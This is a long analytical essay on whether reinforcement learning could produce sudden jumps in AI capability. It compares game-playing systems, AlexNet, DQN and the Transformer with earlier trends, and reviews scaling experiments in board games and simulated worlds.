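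The Elo ratings suggest that dropping human data did not cause a second jump. AlphaGo gained 1,714 points in the 15 months between its match against Fan Hui and its online games of January 2017, or about 114 a month, and every version in that period had learned from human games. At that rate, a program published nine months later would have been rated nearly 5,900, but AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185. This comparison somewhat understates AlphaGo Zero's progress, because it finished training before publication and ratings may be harder to raise near the top. Still, the break in the Go trend came earlier, when a large laboratory combined deep networks, search and plenty of hardware with training on human games.

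Self-play was an old idea. The program NeuroGo was learning Go by self-play in 1996, but it and a later program, RLGO, reached only a weak amateur level. Chess has a similar history. According to Silver and colleagues, NeuroChess learned to evaluate positions with a neural network in the 1990s and won 13% of its games against a standard program. Giraffe, a self-play program from 2015, played about as well as an international master, far below the chess engine Stockfish.

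This history fits the overhang argument fairly well. The method had worked at small scale for twenty years, but it needed better networks and search inside the training loop before large amounts of compute were worth using on it. The history fits Christiano's bet on an early switch less well, because self-play in chess was far behind until one project took it past the champion.

### Chess, shogi and the size of the lead

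Chess AI did not make a large jump when it passed the human champion. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings between 1984 and 2018 that equaled more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The largest it noted equaled four years of progress and came in 2008, when the association moved some programs to faster computers just as a much stronger program, Rybka 3, appeared. The ratings come from games on standard hardware, so they don't include AlphaZero, which ran on Google's own chips.

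AlphaZero scored 57% in its match with Stockfish, counting draws as half a win, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 50 Elo points. Chess programs had been gaining very roughly 50 points a year, so the lead equaled about one year of progress. In the earlier match, played at one minute a move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, which implies a lead of about 100 points. The match conditions therefore changed the apparent size of the jump by a factor of two. Top programs also draw most of their games against one another, which compresses rating differences in chess.

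In shogi, AlphaZero's lead was about 400 points. The main difference between chess and shogi may be how much work people had already done on them. Programmers had tuned chess engines for decades, and a computer first beat a world champion in a match in 1997, while shogi programs had only recently begun to beat human champions. With the same training method and the same number of chips, AlphaZero finished a little ahead of the existing programs in chess and far ahead of them in shogi. This supports Christiano's view that big jumps happen where few people have spent money.

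AlphaZero looks more remarkable on a different measure, the ability to play several games with one design. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and RL, credits it with first showing that a program can be "general *and* strong". AI Impacts had heard the claim that this was a discontinuity but did not investigate it. It asked whether anyone had worked on that goal before, since a jump on a neglected measure is weak evidence about AI in general. Researchers had been building general game-playing systems since the 1990s, though Silver and colleagues describe them as still comparatively weak in 2018. The field was much smaller than computer chess, so the size of the jump is weak evidence of what to expect where competition is fierce.

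### What the loop needs

Go, chess and shogi are unusually easy to learn from experience. Their rules determine which position follows each move, so the program has an exact simulator. It can use this to examine thousands of possible futures, and what it learns holds in real games. Silver and colleagues describe the method as most directly suited to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides can see the whole state of the game.

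The result of a game is also clear and easy to compute, though even in Go this required a suitable scoring rule. Human scoring rules assume that players have settled the boundaries of their territory, which beginners and random players have not done, so DeepMind trained the program with a formal rule that a computer can apply to any final position.

Finally, self-play supplies an opponent of the right strength at every stage. A beginner learns little from playing a champion, because it loses every game whatever it does. A program that plays itself always faces an equal, and the opponent improves as it does. This produces a self-generated curriculum, a sequence of training tasks that the system creates for itself, matched in difficulty to its current ability. To control its curriculum, AlphaGo Zero tested its latest network after every 1,000 training steps in 400 games against the best one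 so far. The latest network took over producing training games only if it won more than 55%. AlphaZero dropped this check and always played with its latest network, with no obvious harm.

These conditions probably explain why AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly throughout training. Few tasks outside games meet all of them. A proof checker gives a clear result, for example, but a mathematician has no opponent who automatically sets theorems of the right difficulty. In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) acknowledged that AI systems that master specific skills often fail when the task changes slightly. Later studies have trained many AlphaZero-style agents of different sizes to measure how strength grows with compute, but they also used games that meet these conditions.

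### StarCraft II and Dota 2

DeepMind's next major game, StarCraft II, was harder. It is a strategy video game in which players see only part of the map and act continuously, so a program cannot search ahead as it does in chess. DeepMind's AlphaStar program returned to using human data. According to Vice, it first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and then another 16,000 by stronger players. Packt Hub reported that imitation alone produced a program that could beat 84% of active players.

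AlphaStar then trained in a league against many copies of itself, including copies frozen at earlier stages. Playing only the latest copy is risky in such a game, because a strategy that beats it may lose to an earlier one. During this stage, DeepMind still used the human games to keep the program exploring a wide range of human strategies. The final version rated above 99.8% of ranked players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, but it could not beat the very best, as Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI* pointed out.

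Developers also train reasoning models with imitation first and RL afterwards, so AlphaStar is a closer precedent for them than AlphaGo Zero. RL added a great deal to a system that was already good, but the step from 84% to 99.8% took a lot of experience. For an earlier version, DeepMind ran the league for 14 days with 16 TPUs for each agent, and each agent experienced up to 200 years of play, according to bit-tech. The training used about 0.6 TPU-years per agent, so the whole league used more. The field's overall progress was slow by comparison. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) puts the time from beginner to high professional level at about 21 years.

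OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game between teams of five. The system started with random behaviour and learned by self-play, without human games. Winning a long match is too rare a signal to learn from at the start, so OpenAI's researchers used human knowledge of the game to design additional rewards for intermediate achievements such as collecting gold and destroying towers.

OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2 through about ten months of training and 45,000 years of simulated play. In August 2018 it lost two matches against professional players at the game's main tournament. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to eight times as much training compute. The method didn't change over those eight months, and ordinary scaling looks this abrupt when the only measure is a win or a loss. The 2019 match used a restricted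 form of the game, with 17 playable characters out of more than a hundred.

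## AlexNet, deep Q-networks and transformers measured against earlier trends

AlphaGo put Go programs about four to six years ahead of their earlier trend. Whether that is a large jump depends on how often other technologies jump and on what happened when other new methods arrived in machine learning. Three useful comparisons from the 2010s are AlexNet in image recognition, deep Q-networks in video games, and the Transformer in machine translation. In all three cases, researchers applied existing chips, data and software to a method that used them better. According to the overhang argument, a switch to RL would do the same.

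### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' survey of technologies that might have jumped in capability gives a rough base rate for such jumps. Its researchers started with about ninety suggested examples. For the promising ones, they chose a measure with a usable historical record, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. They then compared each advance with its earlier trend and judged which results were robust.

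The 38 trends contained 88 advances that came at least ten years early, but AI Impacts considers only 20 of them robust. Fourteen of those 20 came more than a century early, and those fourteen came from ten events. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contain at least one robust leap of that size. This figure probably overstates how often technologies jump, because the researchers looked where jumps seemed likely. Even in these trends, only 1.4% of new data points were large, robust leaps.

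The size of a jump depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and Grace puts the lead at only 11 or 13 years on a curve that allows for this.

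What the trend measures also matters. Sixteen of the trends track one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and they average 4.6 discontinuities each. Six track something close to a product's overall performance, and they contain two discontinuities in total, neither as large as a century of progress at the earlier rate. AI benchmarks that many developers are trying to beat are probably more like measures of overall performance than like ship size. Six trends is a small sample, but it suggests that century-sized jumps on such benchmarks should be rare.

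Some of the largest leaps happened because a fast-improving technology could not compete until it passed a threshold. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed the fastest ocean liners did not average until around 1909, so it would have been about six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the Atlantic. But no aircraft flew the 1,600 miles without stopping until 1919, and by then aircraft had improved so much that the first crossing was about four times as fast as the record liner. Ballistic missiles made a similar leap in 1957, when they gained enough range to cross an ocean. Grace notes that people who had followed the rise in rocket speeds could have predicted that leap.

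RL in language models may have followed a similar path, working well only once pretrained models were good enough. The best benchmark scores could then jump even if RL methods had been improving steadily for years. A forecaster who wants warning of the next switch should therefore follow small experiments with new methods as well as record scores.

Discontinuities also tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change of rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the new materials of the 1980s and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The aircraft speed record rose by 16 miles per hour a year before 1956 and by 129 afterwards. The doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43 after the invention of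 the printing press. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds, progress after a discontinuity is likely to stay faster than it was before.

### AlexNet

In the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples that people had labelled. A program could suggest up to five categories for each photograph, and its answer counted as an error if none was right. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011.

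In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a deep convolutional network with 60 million parameters, in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. A convolutional network scans a picture for small patterns and combines them into larger ones. AlexNet's error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account.

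The old trend was a fall of 2.4 points a year, which predicts an error rate of 23.4% for 2012. AlexNet beat this by 7.0 points, so its lead was

(23.4 − 16.4) ÷ 2.4 ≈ 2.9 years

A straight line is a poor model for an error rate because it eventually falls below zero, and because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore repeats the calculation on two other scales. The first is the logarithm of the error rate, where a steady trend means the same percentage fall each year. The error rate fell by 8.5% in 2011, and at that pace AlexNet was 4.1 years ahead. The second is the reciprocal of the error rate, which is the number of images a program labels for each mistake. This rose from 3.55 in 2010 to 3.88 in 2011 and 6.10 in 2012, which puts AlexNet 5.7 years ahead. AI Impacts rounds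 the straight-line result and these two to 3, 4 and 6 years.

All three results are fragile because they depend on the change between two contests. If the 2010 winner had scored 26.6% instead of 28.2%, the old trend would have been a fall of 0.8 points a year. The straight-line calculation would then put AlexNet almost 11 years ahead, enough for AI Impacts to count it as a substantial discontinuity. The Xerox team that won in 2011 had come second in 2010 with 33.6%. Measured against that team's own progress of 7.8 points in a year, AlexNet was less than three months ahead of trend. That trend isn't reliable either, because the team did worse in 2012 than in 2011.

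The years after 2012 are more informative. The table extends the trend from 2010 and 2011 and shows how far ahead of it the winner was on each scale.

| Year | Winner's error rate | Lead, straight line | Lead, constant percentage fall | Lead, images per mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 3.9 years | 6.9 years | 12.2 years |
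| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 years | 12.2 years | 30.5 years |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 5.3 years | 18.2 years | 69.2 years |

The lead kept growing on every scale. The error rate fell by 36% in AlexNet's year and by 29%, 43% and 47% in the next three, so 2012 looks less like a single leap than the start of faster progress. By 2015 the winning error rate had fallen below a trained person's rate of about 5%, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The organisers retired this part of the contest after 2017, when the winning error rate was 2.25%.

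More effort explains some of the faster progress. Twenty-four teams entered in 2013, more than in the three previous years combined, and 36 entered in 2014. The great majority of the 2013 teams used deep convolutional networks, and nine of them beat AlexNet's score. Competitors adopted the new method within a year of seeing it work. Christiano would have bet on them adopting it earlier, while it was still slightly worse than the old one, but almost nobody did. The small number of teams before 2013 fits his other point, that jumps are larger where few people have invested.

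Most of what AlexNet needed was already available. Convolutional networks dated from the 1980s, shops sold graphics chips (GPUs) for video games, and the contest's organisers had already collected the labelled pictures. The Toronto team added an efficient program for training a large network on GPUs and a new technique called dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to keep it from memorising its examples. AlexNet is a good precedent for redirecting existing resources, but it learned entirely from human labels.

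### Deep Q-networks

DeepMind built a system that learned from its own actions a year later. Its deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play video games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s, by watching the screen and the score. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described how it worked. A convolutional network takes the last four screen images and estimates a number, Q, for each action the player could take. Q is the total reward the program can expect after that action, with later rewards counting for a little less. If the estimates are right, then on average

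Q of an action = reward now + γ × (highest Q available on the next screen)

where γ is a number slightly below 1. Suppose an action earns 1 point, γ is 0.99, and the best action on the next screen has a Q of 10. The right-hand side is then 10.9. If the network had estimated 8, training adjusts it to reduce the squared gap, (10.9 − 8)² ≈ 8.4. The program plays at random to begin with, and later it chooses the action with the highest Q but still makes a random move one time in ten, so that it keeps trying new things.

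Researchers already knew that combining this kind of learning with neural networks could make the estimates diverge, and most had gone back to simpler linear methods. DQN's main remedy was experience replay. The program stored its most recent million frames and trained on small random samples from them, because consecutive frames are too alike to teach the network much. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance fell severely when DeepMind switched replay off. Experience replay fits Yudkowsky's idea of a missing trick, although other researchers had already used it with a small network.

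The 2013 version played seven games. It beat all earlier methods on six of them and an expert human player on three. In the version DeepMind published in February 2015, DQN played 49 games with the same network design and settings for each, and beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43. Kumaran and Hassabis compare it with a professional games tester using

score = 100 × (program − random play) ÷ (human − random play)

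On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human tester's level, DQN scored above 75 on more than half the Atari games. Nobody can sensibly convert these scores into years of progress, because researchers introduced the games as a standard test only about a year before the first DQN results.

The slow progress afterwards is easier to measure. DeepMind needed another five years to build one system that beat the human baseline on every game in the expanded set of 57. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) reported in *Agent57* that the best earlier programs had managed 51 or 52. Agent57 passed the baseline on its first 51 games within 5 billion frames each, or about 2.6 years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. The last game, Skiing, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play. Skiing gives its reward only at the end of a run, which makes it hard to learn which actions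 helped. In Montezuma's Revenge, which was also beaten late, a player may need hundreds of actions to earn any reward. DeepSeek's model faces the same difficulty when all 16 of its answers to a question are wrong.

Average scores hid these failures. MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019, had a higher average than Agent57 across the 57 games, but it did no better than random play on one of them, Venture. Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the human baseline is also fairly low on some games. A new training method could similarly raise the average score on a set of benchmarks a lot without improving performance on tasks with rare or delayed rewards.

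Better algorithms then cut the amount of play needed to learn these games about two-hundredfold in about two years. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes MEME, a successor to Agent57 that needed roughly 390 million frames. On the game Alien, MEME scored about 41,000 after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had scored about 3,000 after a billion. Agent57 eventually scored higher, reaching 253,000 after 90 billion frames. If RL on language models improves as quickly, estimates of its returns based on its early years will be too pessimistic.

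DQN is the only one of the three methods that learned from its own experience, but it did not replace learning from human examples. Earlier Atari programs had also learned by RL, using hand-designed descriptions of the screen, which DQN replaced with features it learned itself. AlphaGo Zero is therefore a closer precedent for dropping human data.

DeepMind relied heavily on existing resources, including a game emulator already available to researchers and the GPU code from AlexNet. Mnih and colleagues cropped the game screens to squares because the AlexNet code expected square images. They also made a version of the overhang argument in advance. TD-Gammon, a neural network trained by self-play, had beaten the best human backgammon players twenty years earlier, and they asked what two decades of better hardware might add to its method. The better hardware added a great deal for Atari games.

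### The Transformer

In June 2017, researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind most of today's language models, in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). They designed it for translation. The leading systems at the time were mostly recurrent networks, which processed a sentence one word at a time, so a 30-word sentence took 30 consecutive steps. The Transformer compares every word with every other word at once, weights each pair by how relevant one word is to the other, and uses the weights to combine information from the whole sentence. This suits GPUs, which are fast because they do many calculations at the same time.

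Researchers score translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a translation overlaps with a human one. The table gives BLEU scores for English to German. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models.

| System | Published | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GNMT + RL | September 2016 | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| MoE | January 2017 | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10^19 |
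| ConvS2S | May 2017 | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10^18 |
| GNMT + RL, ensemble | September 2016 | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | May 2017 | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10^19 |
| Transformer, base model | June 2017 | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, big model | June 2017 | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The big Transformer model was less than two months ahead of the trend for single models, but more than 22 years ahead of the trend for ensembles, which held the overall record. The single-model record rose by 1.43 points between September 2016 and January 2017, and at that pace it would have reached 27.8 by June. The best ensemble score rose by just 0.06 points in eight months. Each trend is based on only two data points, so neither estimate deserves much trust.

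The compute comparison is more convincing. Vaswani and colleagues estimate compute as the number of chips times their speed times the training time. For the big model this is 8 GPUs × 9.5 × 10^12 operations a second × 302,400 seconds (3.5 days), or about 2.3 × 10^19 operations. On English to German, the base model trained in 12 hours and still beat the best earlier ensemble, which had used 23 times as much compute. But on English to French the base model scored 38.1, below every earlier system in the comparison, and only the big model set a record.

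To train the Transformer, Vaswani and colleagues needed only standard public collections of translated sentences, 4.5 million pairs for German and 36 million for French, and one machine with eight GPUs. Much more compute was available. The ConvS2S ensemble for French had used 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about 50 times as much as the big Transformer, so the compute overhang in 2017 was at least 1.7 orders of magnitude.

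The paper's big model used seven times as much compute as its base model but scored only 1.1 BLEU points higher on English-to-German translation, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in compute. These gains were little indication of how capable Transformers would become when developers trained them on a large share of the public web instead of translated sentences.

The larger effect came over the next six years. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that compute grew a millionfold, or six orders of magnitude, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, both of which are Transformers built by OpenAI. Scaling up to the compute ConvS2S had already used would account for fewer than two of those orders of magnitude. Most of the rest required companies to spend far more and build larger clusters of chips, which took years even though the method was public. The Transformer therefore brought a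 moderate improvement in translation with much less compute, and a long period of rapid progress followed. Epoch AI, a research institute, has since compared the Transformer's arrival with reasoning training.

A switch from pretraining to RL could be faster than the switch to transformers, because AI companies already own large clusters that nobody had built in 2017. But the burst of progress would also end sooner, once RL used a large share of those chips.

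### Methods that did not take off

People remember AlexNet, DQN and the Transformer because they worked. A comment under the LessWrong essay *a prior for technological discontinuities* describes a similar filter in AI Impacts' survey. The researchers briefly looked into technologies that someone had suggested might have jumped, and collected data only on those that still seemed promising. Of these strong candidates, 32% contained a large, robust leap, so the share among all technologies must be lower. A fair base rate for training methods would need to include every method that looked promising at small scale, even those that researchers later dropped.

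Some of the forgotten methods closely resembled the successful ones. ConvS2S, ByteNet and the Extended Neural GPU were also designed to avoid the word-by-word processing of recurrent networks, and were developed with much the same chips and data as the Transformer. An ensemble of ConvS2S models narrowly set a record a month before the Transformer appeared. A forecaster in May 2017 could have correctly expected a jump from more parallel designs, but would have had no obvious reason to pick the Transformer's approach over the others.

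This filter matters less for RL on language models than it would for a new idea, because developers have already shown that it works on hard mathematics and code. But a method that succeeds early may not spread to other problems. After TD-Gammon succeeded at backgammon, researchers tried the same approach on chess, Go and checkers, with poorer results. Many concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a program to explore many different positions. TD-Gammon met the first premise of the overhang argument, since it worked with very little compute and computers got faster every year. Even so, self-play did not master Go until about 25 years later.

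## Experiments on how reinforcement learning scales in games and simulated worlds

AlphaGo, AlexNet and the Transformer each combined changes in method, hardware and data, so nobody can say exactly how much each change contributed. Controlled experiments can separate the causes. Researchers train many agents (programs that act in a game or simulated world) with one algorithm and different amounts of compute, and tune the other settings to get the best performance from each amount. The results test the second premise of the overhang argument, that RL improves at a good rate as developers spend more on it.

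The agents in these experiments are small and start without pretraining. The largest runs in the newest study used 10^19 FLOP, about a millionth of the pretraining compute of DeepSeek's larger 2026 model. Such runs can show whether returns to RL are smooth, but they can't be used to estimate the relative slope s in the toy model, because s compares RL with pretraining.

### Elo and small board games

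On the Elo scale, the expected score of player A against player B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

If A leads by 224 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.56), or about 0.275, and A's expected score is 1 ÷ 1.275, or 78%. Now suppose that returns to compute are log-linear, with every tenfold increase adding 224 points. At any scale, an agent then has an expected score of 78% against one trained with a tenth of its compute. Unlike a percentage score, a rating has no built-in maximum.

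Andy Jones, who made the overhang argument about GPT-3 in 2020, tested this with Hex, a game in which players place stones to connect opposite sides of a board. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), he trained about 200 AlphaZero agents on boards from 3 to 9 cells wide. The best agents gained about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute. The same compute produced weaker play on larger boards, but the decline was predictable, so experiments on small boards could forecast the results of experiments that needed more compute. Jones also looked for sudden spikes in performance and found none.

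AlphaZero agents search before each move, and Jones measured how far search can replace training. Agents trained with ten times the compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search compute to play equally well. A developer with spare chips can therefore match the strength of a tenfold larger training run immediately by searching about fifteen times as much, but must do that extra search on every move.

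In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, a game of lining up pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. They trained each configuration six times, because RL results vary widely between runs, and rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents. The best agents gained about 220 rating points per tenfold increase in compute in both games, although a Pentago player can have 288 possible moves and a Connect Four player at most 7. Ratings kept rising at this rate until the agents approached perfect play, and the largest Connect Four networks came within 10 points of a program that plays perfectly.

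The slope in Hex was more than twice as steep. Neumann and Gros do not know why. They suggest that the cause could be differences between the games, or that Jones made his networks both deeper and wider while they changed only the width. Neumann and Gros also left most training settings at standard values. So a slope measured in one study is a poor predictor of the slope in another, even when both use the same algorithm on small board games.

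In the two games tested, the best network size grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in compute. The networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were far smaller than this trend implies. If the trend holds for Go and chess, DeepMind could have trained stronger players in the same time with networks up to a hundred times larger. This is only a possibility, because DeepMind's games and networks differ from those in the experiments.

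### Games without an opponent

Most tasks have no opponent to rate an agent against, so researchers usually report the mean return, the average total reward per game. This number can shoot up while the agent's skill improves at its usual pace. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of Starpilot, a shooting game in which the player earns 1 point per enemy destroyed and 10 for reaching the end of a level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but little more to average 15 or 20.

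They therefore replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the least compute that any model in a family of different sizes needs to reach the same score. If the cheapest way to average 12 points takes 10^15 FLOP, every agent that averages 12 has an intrinsic performance of 10^15. Hilton and colleagues found that this quantity followed a regular law in three kinds of environment, including a one-against-one version of Dota 2:

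I^(−β) = (a ÷ N)^p + (b ÷ E)^q

Here I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, E is the amount of experience, and the other letters are constants fitted to each environment. Performance depends only on the size of the network when experience is plentiful, and only on experience when the network is large enough.

The method is good for choosing a network size but can't show whether ability jumps. The most efficient agents always lie on a straight line, because the method defines their performance by their compute. The method also can't forecast scores that no agent has reached yet.

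Some games did have a measure that changed smoothly with compute. In CoinRun, an agent either collects a coin or fails. In the easy mode, the ratio of failures to successes fell about 2.5-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. On that trend, an agent that succeeds 67% of the time would reach 83%, then 93%, then 97% with successive tenfold increases. The ratio falls steadily, but a plot of the success rate flattens, which makes the method look close to its limit.

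Hilton and colleagues also measured how much more training an agent needs when rewards arrive later. They rewarded an agent for each handwritten digit it labelled correctly, and simulated longer delays by making the algorithm credit each reward to more of the preceding actions. The number of attempts the agent needed to reach 99% accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the length of the delay, so once the delay is long, doubling it about doubles the number of attempts. That is fairly encouraging for training AI on long tasks, but the digits were independent, so the agent never had to discover a long sequence of correct actions, as players must in Montezuma's Revenge.

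### Starpilot and Craftax

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). They predicted the results of larger runs and then did the runs, using a standard RL algorithm called A2C on Starpilot and Craftax. In Craftax, an agent fights, builds and crafts its way down through nine floors of increasingly difficult enemies. When *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) appeared, the best agent averaged only 18% of the maximum reward.

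In the first stage, Zheng and colleagues found good settings for each budget, since settings that suit a small run may not suit a large one. For example, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) found in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* that training on large batches of experience harms small networks but helps large ones. Zheng and colleagues tried 196 combinations of learning rate (the size of each update), batch size and network size at each of seven budgets from 10^14 to 10^17 FLOP. The winner of a noisy comparison may just be lucky, so they resampled their repeated runs 1,000 times, noted the winner each time, and fitted a curve to all the winners. Curves fitted to budgets up to 10^16 FLOP predicted good settings for 10^17. In Craftax, the predicted settings earned an average of 63.5 points, compared with 64.8 for the best settings they found.

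In the second stage, Zheng and colleagues used these settings to find the best network size at each compute budget. Compute equals the FLOP spent on each frame of the game times the number of frames, so with a fixed budget a larger network trains on fewer frames. Performance therefore peaks at an intermediate size. They trained networks of several sizes at six budgets from 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP, ten times each, and fitted a parabola at each budget to find the peak.

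To rate agents that never meet, they had every agent play the same 1,024 reserved versions of the game. For each pair of agents and each version, the one with the higher score won. They converted the win rates into Elo ratings, with an agent that acts at random set to zero. The best ratings at budgets from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP followed

Starpilot: Elo = 241 × log₁₀(compute) − 3,186

Craftax: Elo = 224 × log₁₀(compute) − 1,987

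A tenfold increase in compute thus gives an agent a win rate of about 80% against its predecessor in Starpilot and 78% in Craftax. The table compares these lines with results at 10 and 100 times the largest budget used to fit them.

| Game | Predicted Elo at 10^18 | Best Elo found | Predicted Elo at 10^19 | Elo achieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starpilot | 1,152 | 1,111 | 1,393 | 1,312 |
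| Craftax | 2,043 | 2,088 | 2,267 | 2,186 |

The predictions were good, but at 10^19 FLOP both were about 80 points too high. The agents' ratings matched the predictions for a little under half the compute they used. Going from 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP added about 200 points to the best rating in Starpilot. In Craftax it added only about 100, less than half of what the line predicted. Zheng and colleagues did not search for the best settings at 10^19, which would have taken too much compute. This may explain part of the shortfall, but the results would look the same if the curve were starting to flatten.

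Even so, the largest Craftax agent earned 54.0% of the maximum reward, against 20.6% for the previous best published result. It learned from 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for the earlier agent. A simulator can easily supply that much experience, but the hospitals and laboratories where Silver and Sutton hope AI will learn could not.

### How a measure can create or hide a jump

Zheng and colleagues also fitted straight lines to the mean return. In Starpilot the line fitted the data but predicted larger runs poorly, and in Craftax it did not fit. Fu and colleagues, who trained simulated robots, also avoided extrapolating from return, which they said "can be arbitrary and not predictable". In Zheng and colleagues' study, the same agents produced both sets of numbers, so their progress could look steady or irregular depending on the plot.

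Elo is smoother partly because it records which agent scored higher but not by how much. If a rival always scores 20, an agent that always scores 21 and an agent that always scores 200 both win every comparison with it. If points are worth money, the second agent is a breakthrough and the first hardly matters. Elo can therefore hide a jump that people would care about. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are not very informative in absolute terms where rewards have a real meaning.

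A strict pass mark has the opposite effect. Suppose agents gain 224 points per tenfold increase in compute, and a newspaper reports only whether one can beat a fixed champion five times in a row:

| Compute compared with the champion's | Chance of winning one game | Chance of winning five in a row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One hundredth | 7% | under 0.1% |
| One tenth | 22% | under 0.1% |
| The same | 50% | 3% |
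| 10 times | 78% | 30% |
| 100 times | 93% | 69% |

The agents' ratings rise by the same amount in every row, although the last column looks like a sudden new ability. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that abilities also seem to appear suddenly in larger language models because researchers chose measures that make steady improvement look abrupt.

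Discontinuous measures do not explain every sharp transition. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models from different random starting points to add numbers and scored them on a continuous measure, the largest error on any single token. The models' scores still fell into separate clusters. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites several more studies that found sharp transitions on continuous measures.

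Abrupt changes also occur in RL. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained simulated robots to reach goals using networks much deeper than the two to five layers usual in RL. Performance often leapt at a particular depth, such as 8 layers for a robot in a large maze and 64 for a humanoid in a U-shaped one. The score counts the time a robot spends close to its goal, so a robot that stops just outside that range earns nothing, which may exaggerate the leaps. But the robots' behaviour changed too. With 4 layers the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, with 16 it walked, and with 256 it vaulted over a wall.

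Wang and colleagues changed the depth of the network without tuning everything else for each compute budget, so their results are not a scaling curve like Zheng's. They do suggest one way that learning from experience in particular could produce sharp gains, since better agents collect better data and then improve further by learning from it. When a shallow network explored the maze and collected the data, deep and shallow learners both did badly. When a deep network collected the data, the deep learner did far better than the shallow one.

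### Plateaus and reversals

In Craftax, Zheng and colleagues found that the larger of two networks performed better at 10^14 FLOP, worse at 3 × 10^14 and better again at 10^15. They conjecture that the game's design caused this reversal in the scaling trend. An agent must defeat at least eight enemies to leave most floors, but the door out of the first floor is always open. Agents first learned to fight, which is easier than finding the door. At around 3 × 10^14 FLOP they learned to go through the door and stopped fighting. Because they were replacing one skill with another, they did not need a larger network, and the smaller one had seen more of the game for the same compute. The agents' success rates at each task fit this explanation.

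They connect it to "ray interference", which Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, had identified in much simpler problems. It arises when two conditions hold together: learning one skill disturbs another in the same network, and the agent's current behaviour determines what data it gets. If an agent performs a skill correctly a fraction J of the time, the strength of the training signal for that skill is proportional to

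J × (1 − J) in RL, and 1 − J when learning from correct examples

When an agent's performance J is only 1%, the RL signal is a hundred times weaker than the signal from correct examples. One skill therefore improves while the others stall, and the agent's performance plateaus until it begins to learn the next skill. With eight skills, Schaul and colleagues found that each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. Learning from correct examples produced no plateaus. In language models, pretraining should shorten the plateaus, except for skills that the pretrained model almost never shows.

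Reversals can appear in Elo ratings too. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that larger networks played Checkers and Oware (an African board game) better up to a certain size and worse beyond it. The Oware agents had not reached perfect play, because agents with other settings reached higher ratings. In both games, players remove pieces until few positions are possible, so the same endings come up often in training. In Oware, the largest networks got better at these easy endings but forgot what they had learned about openings, which matter much more.

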